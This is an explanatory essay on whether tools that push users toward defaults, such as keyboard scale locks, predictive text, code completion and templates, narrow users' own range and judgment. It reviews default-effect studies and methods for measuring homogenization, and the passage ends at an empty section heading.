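# Do tools that steer users to defaults narrow the users' own judgment?

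## Defaults, constraints and suggestions in everyday tools

A default is the option a tool offers first, or applies if the user doesn't choose another. Software for writing, programming, music and design is full of defaults. Some are settings, such as a typeface or a tempo, but many tools also correct a note, finish a sentence or fill in a line of code while the user works. Default-enforcing assistance is any help that makes the tool's default easier to take than the alternatives. Such help clearly shapes the work people do with it. It is harder to establish whether it also changes the people, so that they produce a narrower range of work or choose less well once the help is gone.

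### Four tools

The Launchkey Mini 25, a small piano-style keyboard for making music with a computer, has a scale lock. A scale is the set of notes a tune mainly draws on (C major uses seven of the twelve notes in an octave). When the player presses the Scale button, the keyboard changes any note outside the chosen scale to the nearest note inside it, according to Novation's user guide. Another setting silences the keys outside the scale. With either setting, the player can't play a note outside the scale, whether by mistake or on purpose.

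Predictive text offers suggestions that the user can ignore. In Gmail, Smart Compose shows a possible continuation of the sentence as the writer types. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* lists Tab as the key that accepts it, and a writer who doesn't want it can keep typing. Code completion works in much the same way. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes how Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shows dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor, which the programmer can accept in full, accept in part or type past.

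A page template in a word processor or website builder sets the margins, columns, typefaces and heading sizes before the user writes anything. The user then fills in the slots, which some templates fix in place and others let the user drag anywhere.

The scale lock and the rigid template are constraint-based help, which removes or blocks options, while Smart Compose and Copilot are suggestion-based help, which proposes an option and leaves the others open. A player with the lock on therefore never hears how an F sharp would have sounded in a tune in C major. A writer with predictive text can still write any sentence, but may see the tool's suggestion before they have finished forming their own.

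Real tools mix defaults and constraints. The Launchkey's scale lock is a constraint, but the player can turn it off, so it acts as a strong default. It also has default settings of its own: it offers thirty scales, but a player who presses Scale and changes nothing else gets C major, with notes outside the scale rounded to notes in it. Ableton Live 11, a music production program, has a milder version. According to Sound On Sound, its scale setting highlights the notes in the scale and can hide the empty rows outside it, but doesn't correct what the player enters.

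Suggestions also vary in how strongly they steer the user. Copilot may have several completions for the same spot, and GitHub's documentation says the programmer can choose among them or reject them all. But Tab accepts the one on display, while seeing the next one takes a separate shortcut (Alt and a bracket key on Linux, according to GitHub's list of keyboard shortcuts), so the first completion is the easiest to accept. Predictive text on phones can steer more strongly. According to an older iPhone guide, Apple's *Use predictive text on iPhone*, typing a space or a punctuation mark accepts a highlighted suggestion. Since nearly every word ends in one or the other, a person who keeps typing accepts the suggestion unless they act to refuse it. AppleToolBox, a how-to site, describes the Space bar doing the same in iOS 26 for predictions that complete whole phrases. Gmail's suggestion lapses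 unless the writer presses Tab, so although both are predictive text, only the iPhone's is a default in the strict sense.

So a feature's label is a poor guide to how strongly it steers users. Better guides are what happens if the user does nothing and how many steps it takes to reach the next option.

### Why people take defaults

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, give three reasons why people stick with defaults. The first is effort, both the physical work of changing the option and the mental work of deciding what one wants. The second is implied endorsement, where people assume that whoever set the default recommends it. The third is that the default becomes a reference point. People treat it as something they already have and weigh the alternatives as gains or losses against it.

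All of these appear in the tools above. Pressing Tab is less work than typing the line. A new programmer may suppose that the completion reflects how competent people write that code. And once a suggested sentence is on the screen, the writer's own half-formed version competes with it.

The reference-point explanation is the least obvious, and Dinner and colleagues tested it most directly. Participants imagined that a contractor had just renovated their home and installed either cheap, inefficient incandescent light bulbs or efficient fluorescent ones that cost six times as much. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs without charging for labor. When the incandescent bulbs were already installed, 43.8% of participants chose them, compared with 20.2% when the fluorescent bulbs were installed.

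Participants also wrote down their thoughts about the choice. The proposed mechanism is that people making a choice ask themselves a series of questions, such as "what is good about this one?", and that answering the earlier questions makes it harder to recall answers to the later ones. A default makes people start with its merits, so they think of more reasons for it and fewer against it, and this imbalance leads them to prefer it. In the first experiment, participants' lists showed this imbalance, which statistically accounted for the default's effect on choice.

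A further experiment controlled which bulb participants had to argue for first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when they began with the case for the default bulb, but by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when they began with the case for the alternative. With 126 people across four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest remaining effect, but the drop is large. Neither decision time nor participants' sense of what the contractor wanted predicted who took the default. This is limited evidence against effort and endorsement as explanations, because someone else was going to change the bulbs and the contractor was invented.

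There is better evidence that people read defaults as endorsements. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a preregistered replication, with 602 Americans, of three studies that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2006. Participants took a policymaker's choice of default, for organ donation or a retirement plan, as a sign of what the policymaker personally preferred and thought others should do. They also drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes in a new condition with no default. Those conclusions were similar to the ones they drew from a default of not enrolling, and differed more from the ones they drew from a default of enrolling. If this carries over to software, which participants in these studies didn't use, content that a tool puts on the page would seem more like a recommendation than a blank page would.

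Endorsement can also backfire, since it depends on trust in the source. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) summarizes a study which found that skeptical shoppers moved away from the default settings for products such as computers and vacation packages.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in version, where it applies only if the person asks for it. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, this was about 27 percentage points.

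Results varied widely around that average. Forty-six of the datasets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant reversal. About 98% of the variation between results was beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices and apparently smaller ones in environmental choices. Effects were also larger where two trained raters judged that the design implied a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. A model that included all these factors still left most of the variation unexplained.

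The raters' scores for ease made no difference, which is surprising if defaults work mainly through laziness. Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, because the scores were rough and the experiments seldom varied how hard it was to switch. In real systems, the difficulty does vary. Chile went from letting people decline organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarized statement, and changing a software default can take a single key press or a search through several layers of menus. The finding is therefore a poor reason to ignore effort when judging a tool.

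The 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults, but a tool's designer will usually want to know the difference between having a default and having none. The two can be very different. In an online experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein (2003), which White and colleagues recount, 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Nearly all of the gap between the two defaults came from the default of not donating.

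White and colleagues collected cases where defaults failed. In the starkest, a study by Reiter and colleagues (2012), 75% of parents accepted human papillomavirus vaccination for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52% did when vaccination was the default. The proposed explanation is that parents can think about a vaccine for as long as they like, whereas taxi passengers choose a tip as they are getting out of the car. In four experiments on donations, White and colleagues found that defaults influenced people more when they decided quickly, and had little or no effect when they took longer. In some of the experiments, the quick group had two seconds to decide.

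This seems to conflict with the light-bulb study, where fast and slow deciders took the default about equally often. But the fast group averaged 23 seconds, which White and colleagues argue was too long to show the effect. If they are right, defaults should have a strong effect in predictive text and code completion, because a typist deals with a suggestion in a second or so. That extrapolates from one-off donations to something a person does hundreds of times a day. Repetition could strengthen the effect if people stop noticing the suggestions, or weaken it if they get good at ignoring them.

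A default is a kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option available. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses in which the small average benefit of nudges became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Studies of defaults seem less affected by this bias. When Jachimowicz and colleagues filled in the results that seemed to be missing from their collection of default studies, the average effect rose to 0.80, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

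Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging nudge studies that have little in common. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the headline figure is at best the center of a wide distribution and doesn't give the effect of any particular intervention. This criticism applies fully to defaults. It seems safe to expect that a default will usually make people more likely to choose it, but not that a given scale lock or completion engine will have a 27-point effect. Designers who want a figure for their own tool would need to measure it.

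### What might change in the user

All of these figures describe what people choose while the default is in place. Whether a default still affects people after it is removed is a separate question, and several different claims about it are easy to confuse. Suppose a class of music students spends a term writing tunes with the scale lock set to C major. Someone worried about the lock might be asking any of the following questions.

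- **Is the work done with the help more alike?** With the lock on, every tune uses the same seven notes, so the group range (how much different people's work differs) will probably be smaller than in a class without it. A fall in group range is called homogenization.
- **Is the unaided output more alike?** Unaided output is what people produce with the tool switched off. The students might now roam over all twelve notes, or they might stay on the white keys out of habit. An effect of the help that remains in unaided output is carry-over. One form it could take is fixation, the tendency to reuse features of an example one has seen even when asked to depart from it.
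- **Does unaided skill fall?** The students may no longer be able to find the notes of a scale by hand, or may never have learned to.
- **Does judgment worsen?** Judgment is the ability to tell better options from worse ones and to choose between them without help. Here one would play the students two endings to a tune and see whether they can still pick the better one.

When students work with the lock on, the tool and the student together produce the similarity in their work, and it could disappear when the lock comes off. Only the questions about unaided output, skill and judgment concern the tool's lasting effect on the user. Answering them requires a withdrawal test, an experiment that gives some people the help, takes it away, and compares their unaided output with that of people who never had it. Even a solid finding that emails written with predictive text resemble each other can't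 replace such a test.

Skill, range and judgment can also vary independently. One student may have clumsy fingers but an excellent ear, so her skill has dropped but her judgment hasn't. Another may keep writing in C major because she has thought about it and likes it. A third may use all twelve notes more or less at random, which gives her a wide range but suggests no judgment.

Individual range (how much one person's outputs differ from each other) should be considered separately from group range (how much people's outputs differ from other people's), because one can change without the other. Google says that Gmail's Smart Compose tailors its suggestions to the way the user normally writes by default, and gives generic ones when that setting is off. Generic suggestions could draw everybody toward the same phrases, while personalized ones might make each person more repetitive but leave people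 as different from each other as before.

A narrower range is not always a loss. Beginners at the keyboard play a wide variety of notes, many of them mistakes, and part of learning is making fewer of those mistakes. Novation's *Using Scales on the SL MkIII*, the guide to another of the company's keyboards, recommends the scale lock to beginners who want to start learning chords and scales. This is a manufacturer's pitch, not evidence, but the idea is reasonable. If the lock teaches students which notes fit, the tunes they write without it should be less varied and better. The natural next step would be fading, which means gradually reducing the help as the user learns to do without it. The same drop in variety would be harmful in an experienced composer who used to leave the scale on purpose and to good effect. Counting the notes used can't distinguish these two cases, so any test of range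 also needs an independent measure of whether the work is good.

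## Why a default might outlast the tool that set it

Suppose the scale lock comes off and the music students go on writing in C major. They may have learned that going along with the tool brings rewards, or they may be repeating what they did last time. They may remember tunes they wrote under the lock and come up with new ones that resemble them. Or they may have relied on the lock to fix wrong notes and never learned to hear those notes. Researchers have studied all four causes, mostly separately and mostly outside software. The causes imply different outcomes when the help stops, so it matters which is at work.

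### Learned trust in defaults

People who use a tool with good defaults learn to accept them, which is sensible as long as the defaults stay good. De Haan and Linde (2018), in *'Good Nudge Lullaby'*, tested what happens when they don't. They gave participants a long series of difficult choices, each among six options. For one group, the default was always the best option for the first 25 rounds and random after that. A control group got random defaults throughout.

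While the defaults were good, that group took them almost every time. The control group also chose the default more often than the other options, although the default was no better. After the switch, participants soon noticed that something had changed and many stopped taking the default, according to NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), an article from the Norwegian business school where de Haan worked. But the group that had been given good defaults was still more likely to take the default than the control group, and as a result its later choices were worse than those of people who had never had useful defaults.

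*Nudge lullaby* (2011), an early working-paper version of the study, reports that the loss remained after controlling for a rough measure of effort, so laziness probably doesn't explain all of it. The loss was statistically significant for men but not for women, which doesn't in itself show that the sexes differ. De Haan attributes the loss to an error of thinking that makes a choice more attractive because one has made it before. Since participants faced many separate tasks, they had presumably learned to like taking the default, whatever it was.

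Some of the later loss could also come from missing skill rather than misplaced trust, because people who accepted the default for 25 rounds got little practice at comparing six options, while the control group got a lot. Removing the default from the later rounds would separate these explanations, since people would have no default to trust but would still choose worse if they lacked practice. The current experiment is more like a code editor whose completions become unreliable when the programmer moves to an unfamiliar library than an editor with completion switched off.

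Trust also seems to depend on where people think a default comes from. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), a doctoral thesis, reports that participants favored the default under every selection rule except a random one. They also tended to rank the non-random rules above having no default. De Haan and Linde's control group, however, favored random defaults, so it isn't clear how much people discount a default they have no reason to trust.

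People can unlearn this trust quickly under the right conditions. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024), participants chose 100 times between a recommended default and an alternative, and after each choice they saw what both would have earned. For some participants, the default always earned slightly more. For others, it earned one point less in 90% of trials but ten points more in the rest, which made it slightly better on average. In the version where the computer preselected the default, about 90% of participants accepted it at first. Where the default usually earned less, acceptance fell to 38% by the third trial and averaged 33% over the whole experiment, compared with 89% where it always earned more.

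These participants abandoned a default that usually looked bad, even though it was good for them. Roth and colleagues attribute this to people relying on a handful of past cases. A random sample of five trials has only a 41% chance of including an event that happens in a tenth of trials, so a person who relies on five memories will often miss the rare large loss that the default prevents.

The researchers expect this backfire only under certain conditions. The options swapped sides at random, so participants could not have told them apart without the recommendation. If the options had stayed in place, their model predicts that the default would still have had a small effect after 100 trials (46% choosing the safe option, compared with 40% without a default).

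The feedback in this study was also far better than most tools provide. A programmer whose accepted completion fails a test gets similar feedback, but a writer who accepts a suggested phrase never sees the sentence they would have written instead, so they have little evidence that would teach them to trust the tool less. If learned trust matters at all, I expect it to last longest in work like writing, where a poor suggestion is hard to recognize.

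### Repeating the earlier choice

Someone may also stick with an option because they have chosen it before, even if a default led them to it. Self-perception theory, from social psychology, holds that people partly work out what they like by looking at what they have done. A person who doesn't notice the default's influence may conclude that they took the option because they wanted it. People may also repeat a choice because they like to be consistent.

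In *The Effects of Nudges*, Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse (2021) ran three two-day online experiments to test whether a default still affects people's choices after it is removed. In two of them, participants chose between a 7-minute survey and a 12-minute one that paid nothing extra but would help the researchers. In the third, they made ten imaginary purchases in an online supermarket, choosing from four products each time. On the first day, half the participants found the longer survey or a healthier product already selected. On the second day, nobody had a default.

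| Experiment | Participants | Chose the promoted option on day 1 (default vs. none) | Chose it on day 2 (same groups, no default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey length | 1,077 | 57.2% vs. 50.9% | 51.4% vs. 45.6% |
| Survey length, repeated | 1,036 | 64.3% vs. 55.5% | 62.5% vs. 53.2% |
| Food | 969 | 29.4% vs. 22.7% | 25.5% vs. 23.5% |

In both survey experiments, the gap between the groups was about as large on the second day as on the first. The first result is shaky because the second-day gap just missed statistical significance. The researchers had also recruited more people after an initial batch showed no clear effect of the default, which raises the risk of a false positive. The repeat is more convincing because the gap was clearly significant on both days. In the food experiment, the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 2.0 and was no longer significant. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues point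 out that the food task involved more choices and more options than the surveys, and had no real consequences. Work with a writing or coding tool has real consequences, as the surveys did, but involves many small choices, as the food task did.

The experiments are weaker evidence about why the choice carried over. People who picked the longer survey had a better opinion of long surveys, and a statistical model linked that opinion to their choice the next day. But average opinion was practically identical in the groups with and without the default, and it should have differed if the default had changed people's attitudes. People who already liked long surveys may have picked them both times.

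Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that defaults can change attitudes. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly assigned some employees in Afghanistan to be enrolled by default in a savings account linked to their salary. This raised participation by 40 percentage points, changed employees' attitudes toward saving, and made them more likely to decide actively to save. But employees with an account can also watch their balance grow, which could make them like saving for reasons unrelated to self-perception.

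If people mistake a default's influence for their own preference, pointing out the default should weaken the carry-over. *The effect of transparency on the temporal spillover effect of default nudges* (van Rookhuijzen, de Vet and Adriaanse, 2023) tested this with the survey task on 1,258 people and found no weakening. The researchers told one group that the preselected option was there to encourage people to take the longer survey, and that people are usually unaware of its influence. The next day, 47.8% of this group chose the longer survey, compared with 40.5% of those who had the default without the explanation and 33.5% of those who had no default. This result fits a wish to be consistent better than it fits mistaken self-perception. However, the explanation also repeated the researchers' request, so it may have added some pressure to comply.

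The effect isn't reliable, either. In a companion study of 1,270 people, the unexplained default made no significant difference on either day, and a footnote mentions an earlier, very similar study in which neither kind of default carried over. All of these experiments used one exposure and a one-day gap. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues cite a longer 2018 study by Venema and others, who used a default to encourage office workers to work standing up for two weeks. The effect was weaker but still noticeable two months later, though the data covered the group as a whole, not individual workers.

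A default's effect seems much less likely to carry over when the next choice is a different one. In *Nudge for Good?*, Ghesla, Grieder and Schmitz (2019) gave students in Zurich 100 points to split between themselves and a charity. One group had to type in a donation. A second group started with a donation of 100 points already entered, which they could overtype. A third also started at 100, but had to drag 48 sliders into position before changing it. The average donations were 27, 34 and 59 points. After a short reasoning test, everyone split another 200 points with a stranger, with no default. The three groups gave an average of 36, 40 and 41 points, and the differences weren't significant. The researchers had expected people who gave more to charity to feel entitled to give less afterward, but the default seemed to have no effect on later giving in either direction.

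Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues argue in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (2020) that accepting a default takes little thought, so people learn little about their own preferences from it. Accepting a default should therefore affect later choices less than actively choosing the same thing would. In one experiment, 1,589 participants planned a trip by choosing a hotel and then a rental car. The luxury hotel cost only $5 a night more than the standard one, so more than 90% took it whether or not it was the default. When the hotel choice had no default, 45.1% went on to choose the luxury car. When the luxury hotel was the default, 33.3% did, about the same as the 31.6% among people who chose a car before seeing any hotels.

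Defaults also weakened the influence of earlier prices. Participants in another experiment chose a hotel in Toronto, where the luxury option cost either $5 or $150 extra, and then one in Montreal, where it cost $30 extra. After the $150 difference, $30 looked cheap, and 66.7% chose the luxury option in Montreal, compared with 38.2% after the $5 difference. When the Toronto choice came with a default, the figures were closer, at 61.0% and 45.4%.

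The default did not significantly change the first choice in any of the three online experiments, so these results mainly concern people who would have taken the option anyway. They are less informative about people whom a default actually steers. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues' 2023 data weakly suggest that such people do repeat their choice when they face the same decision again. Among those who took the longer survey on the first day, about 78% of the group with the unexplained default and 77% of the control group took it again on the second.

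The findings are compatible if a default can create a habit in one situation without changing people's general taste. A writer who has accepted the same suggested greeting for months might keep typing it by hand after the suggestions stop, but wouldn't become more formulaic in the rest of the email.

### Fixation on examples

People who write, compose or design have to come up with options as well as choose among them, and an example can influence what comes to mind. In the classic demonstration, *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith gave engineering students problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students got only the problem, while others also got a sketch of one possible solution.

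Students who had seen an example sketch produced a similar number of designs to those who had not, but they reused more of the sketch's features, including its faults. In the coffee-cup task, the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, yet students whose example contained them were more likely to include them. Jansson and Smith found this fixation in professional engineers too. Researchers have since looked for it in people who use image generators.

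This seems to happen because a concrete solution, once in mind, makes other solutions harder to think of. Neither trust nor a wish for consistency explains it well, since the students hadn't chosen the example and, in the coffee-cup task, had been told to avoid some of its features. If a concrete solution does have this effect, switching off the tool wouldn't help straight away, because the user would still remember what it had suggested. Users who had seen the same suggestion would also drift toward the same ideas, so the group would produce a narrower range of ideas even when working without the tool.

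Jansson and Smith's participants worked on the problem for which they had just seen an example, much like a designer who looks at a template and then closes it to start sketching. Their results are a poor guide to whether the effect would last until the designer worked on a different job the next month.

### Dependence on guidance during practice

Help can also make a skill harder to learn. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter made the best-known version of this argument in *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* (1984), a review of research on how people learn movements. According to their guidance hypothesis, feedback about how close an attempt came to its target tells learners how to correct the next one, so they do well in practice. But if feedback comes after every attempt, they can rely on it instead of learning to judge their own movements by sight, sound and feel. When the feedback stops,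 they can't detect their errors well, and their performance drops.

The review also distinguished performance during practice from learning, which shows up only in a later test that everyone takes under the same conditions. Someone who performs better with help may have learned less.

Later experiments gave the hypothesis mixed support. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) found that people who got feedback on only half of their practice attempts did better in a later test without feedback than people who got it every time. But Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) found that frequent feedback helped people learn a more complex task on a ski simulator. A beginner at something complicated may need all the information available. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to test for dependence, but not to assume that more help always means less learning.

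The hypothesis also applies only loosely to creative software. Learners get feedback after they make an error, whereas a scale lock corrects the error before they hear it, so they have even less chance to learn from it. Studies of singers who practice with a visual display of their pitch are closer to the original hypothesis. If dependence is the problem, the obvious remedy is fading, which requires learners to judge for themselves in a growing share of attempts.

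Dependence on a tool doesn't necessarily make people's work more alike. Students who never learned to find the scale by ear might use wrong notes throughout their tunes once the lock was turned off. Their tunes would then vary more than those of students who had practiced without the lock, but their skill and judgment would be worse.

### Which causes fit which tools

Learned trust mainly concerns suggestion-based help, because people can only learn to accept offers they could have refused. A player can't accept or refuse individual corrections from a scale lock, though they may come to trust the lock itself and leave it on. Repetition also applies best to suggestions, because users can see an accepted suggestion as their own choice. There is little evidence on constraints. Ghesla and colleagues came closest with a slider task that made the default laborious to escape, but they tested only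 whether the effect carried over to a different decision.

Either kind of help could lead to fixation. Completions and templates both show the user a concrete example. A scale lock shows no example, but the tunes a student writes with it could become examples for later ones. Dependence is most plausible with constraints that silently correct mistakes, but it could also develop when suggestions appear so early that the user rarely makes a first attempt.

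Because real tools mix these kinds of help, more than one cause may be at work. Certain results would help to separate them.

| Cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Learned trust | Former users accept poor defaults more often than other people, but choose just as well when there is no default |
| Repetition | They pick the tool's old option again in the same situation, but not in a new one |
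| Fixation | Features of the tool's examples turn up in their new work, even when the instructions rule those features out |
| Dependence | They make more mistakes without help and notice fewer of them, with no particular pull toward the tool's old options |

Testing users only with the tool switched off would reveal repetition, fixation or dependence, but it could miss learned trust. A programmer who writes good code in a plain editor may still accept bad completions as soon as they reappear. To detect that trust, the test also needs a round with the tool back on and some of its suggestions deliberately made worse.

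## Measuring the range of what people produce

To find out whether a tool has narrowed people's work, researchers need to measure how much that work varies, and they usually do this in one of two ways. For text, they measure how similar the pieces are in meaning. For choices that can be counted, such as the key of a tune, they measure how evenly people spread across the options.

### Similarity between texts

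A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so "turn old tires into flower pots" and "grow plants in worn-out tires" should end up close together, although "tires" is the only word they share. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. The smaller the angle θ between two arrows, the closer the meanings, and cosine similarity turns that angle into a score:

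$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. Arrows score 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Researchers typically measure a group's range by embedding each person's text, computing the similarity of every pair of texts and averaging the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three writers have ideas at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Two of the pairs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the third is 120 degrees apart and has a similarity of −0.5, so the mean is 0.17. Three other writers have ideas at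 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Their pairs score 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77, with a mean of 0.88, so this group has a much narrower range.

A similarity score like 0.88 means little by itself, because different embedding models give the same texts different scores, and many score even unrelated passages well above zero. The useful figure is the difference between two groups' scores from the same model.

Cosine similarity also matches human impressions only roughly. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 11 people whether the two AI-written responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with the majority's verdicts, compared with 0.63 for a measure of word overlap. Language models reached 0.90 to 0.94 when the researchers told them what kind of difference matters for each type of task.

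That advantage largely disappeared in creative writing, where embeddings scored 0.79 and the three model judges scored between 0.67 and 0.87. People also agreed with each other least on creative writing, which limits how well any measure can score. The study was small and used machine-written text, but it suggests that researchers who rely on embeddings should also have people compare a sample of the work.

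### Spread over countable choices

When people choose from a list, the standard measure of spread is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Each *p* is the share of choices that go to one option, and the result is in bits. If a class of music students writes equally often in four keys, the entropy is 2 bits. If another class writes 85% of its tunes in C major and 5% in each of the other three keys, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 4 for the first class and about 1.8 for the second. Both classes use four keys, but the second has slightly less variety than a class that divides its tunes evenly between two.

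Entropy doesn't measure how different the options are. A class split evenly between C major and G major, which share six notes, gets the same score as one split evenly between C major and F sharp major, which share two. Small samples also make entropy look too low. A student who has written four tunes can't score above 2 bits, however varied the tunes are, so a fair comparison uses the same number of tunes from each student.

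### When the measures disagree

A body of work can narrow on one measure, such as the range of each person's work, and hold steady on another, such as the range of the group's. In one class of four students, everyone writes one tune in each of four keys. In another, each student writes four tunes in a single key, with a different key for each student. The distribution of keys has the same entropy in both classes, but the variety is within each student's work in the first class and between students in the second.

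| Class | Average entropy of one student's tunes | Part due to differences between students | Entropy of all the tunes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses all four keys | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Everyone keeps to their own key | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The first two columns add up to the third when everyone contributes the same number of pieces. A study that reports only the total could therefore miss the effect of a tool that makes each person repetitive in their own way. With embeddings, researchers can make the same distinction by computing similarity within each person's work separately from similarity between different people's work.

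Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, measured how similar 1,271 ideas from 36 people were. Each person did two open-ended tasks with ChatGPT and two with a creativity tool that didn't use AI. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the other tool, but each person's own ideas were not. A user looking only at their own list would therefore have had no reason to suspect that their ideas had become more like other people's. Since everyone used one of the tools for every task, the study doesn't show how either compares with working alone.

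Wording and ideas can also diverge. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analyzed more than 880,000 texts. When language models polished or rewrote a text, its core content survived, but the variance in writing complexity across texts fell by 21% to 50%. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose the reverse, that AI makes the surface of people's writing more varied while the underlying ideas converge. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. Both accounts can be right. A model that polishes a finished draft is unlikely to change its ideas, but an applicant who asks for help with a blank page may take the ideas from the model. A study of code on Kaggle, a data-science competition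 site, similarly separates syntax from approach.

Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that writing from different language models is similar in meaning but differs in form, and that embedding similarity hides this. They studied the models' own writing, but the same problem would arise with people's, so anyone testing a writing tool needs at least one measure of style and one of content.

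Range and quality need separate measures too. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 1,375 student essays on two set topics, each under three different instructions. Another model scored the rewrites, the originals and a set written entirely by AI, 6,875 essays in all, on six structural features. Quality rose in the rewritten essays, while the variance in how they held together fell by 70% to 78%. The range of perspectives widened, and argument depth became more varied when the instructions were specific.

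A model rewrote the essays without any student taking part, so the study doesn't show how students work with a model. The evidence for the quality gain is weaker than the evidence for the drop in variance, because language models tend to favor machine-written text when they grade. The drop in variance isn't necessarily a loss, since it could come from weak essays catching up with strong ones, which Inoshita and colleagues say may be good for students.

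Averages can also hide how variety was lost, since mean similarity can rise because all the pieces have become a little more alike or because a few very unusual ones have disappeared. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the result of AI help with stories as "higher average quality but fewer distinctive outliers". Losing outliers matters a lot to a publisher looking for one remarkable story, but much less to a company that needs a thousand competent emails. Researchers can check for this loss by counting how many new ideas each additional piece contributes. According to Inoshita and colleagues, an earlier study of 2,200 college admissions essays did this and found that human-written essays kept adding more new ideas than essays by GPT-4.

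### Statistical traps

The most common way to overstate a result is to treat similarity scores for pairs of people as independent data. Thirty people make 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), but each person is in 29 of them, so one writer's bizarre idea lowers 29 scores together. If scores that share a person have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error of the mean (how far the mean is likely to be off by chance) is about 2.6 times what it would be for 435 independent scores. A difference that looked like three standard errors, which most researchers would call solid, would really be a little over one and could easily be due to chance.

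Researchers can avoid this by shuffling people rather than pairs. They randomly reassign the labels "had help" and "had no help" among everyone in the experiment, then recompute the gap in mean similarity. They repeat this several thousand times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

The choice of unit also affects how big the effect looks. Researchers usually express the gap in standard deviations so they can compare studies with different scales. Suppose help raises mean similarity from 0.50 to 0.53. If the scores for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the effect is 0.2. Another team might first average each person's similarity to everybody else. Those averages vary less, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the same rise becomes an effect of 0.5.

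Longer texts can measure as more similar even when no one has dropped an idea. The embedding of a text that contains two ideas tends to lie somewhere between the embeddings of each. If the first and third of the writers at 0, 60 and 120 degrees add the second writer's idea to their own, their texts move to about 30 and 90 degrees, and the group's mean similarity rises from 0.17 to 0.74. The group still has all three ideas, and two of its members have a wider individual range than before. If help makes people write more, the added length may therefore explain part of any rise in similarity. Splitting the texts into single ideas before embedding them removes most of the problem, and comparing excerpts of equal length reduces it.

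Topic has an even more obvious effect, since two essays about car-free cities will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about the Electoral College. Inoshita and colleagues controlled for this by using essays that students had written on the same topics with the same instructions and source materials. But if people choose their own topics and the tool nudges everyone toward the same few, holding the topic fixed removes the effect the researchers want to find. In that case, they should measure the spread of topics separately, for instance with entropy.

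### A separate test for judgment

None of these measures captures judgment, which needs a test in which people choose.

Researchers can have people pick the best of their own ideas. For example, a student writes ten endings to a tune and names her favorite. Independent judges then rate all ten, without knowing which one she picked or whether she had trained with a scale lock. Suppose her endings average 5 out of 10, the best scores 8 and her favorite scores 7. Her choice gained two of the three points available above the average, or 67%. Someone choosing at random would gain nothing on average.

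Even a student with perfect judgment would usually score below 100%, because the judges' ratings are partly luck and the top-rated ending was probably luckier than most. The score also becomes useless if all ten endings are about equally good, which could easily happen after a tool has narrowed someone's range. The students should therefore also choose from a set of endings that is the same for everyone. Researchers can use this common set to test whether former users of a tool choose worse, and look at those users' own endings to see whether they had anything good to choose from.

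### The pooled result for work done with help

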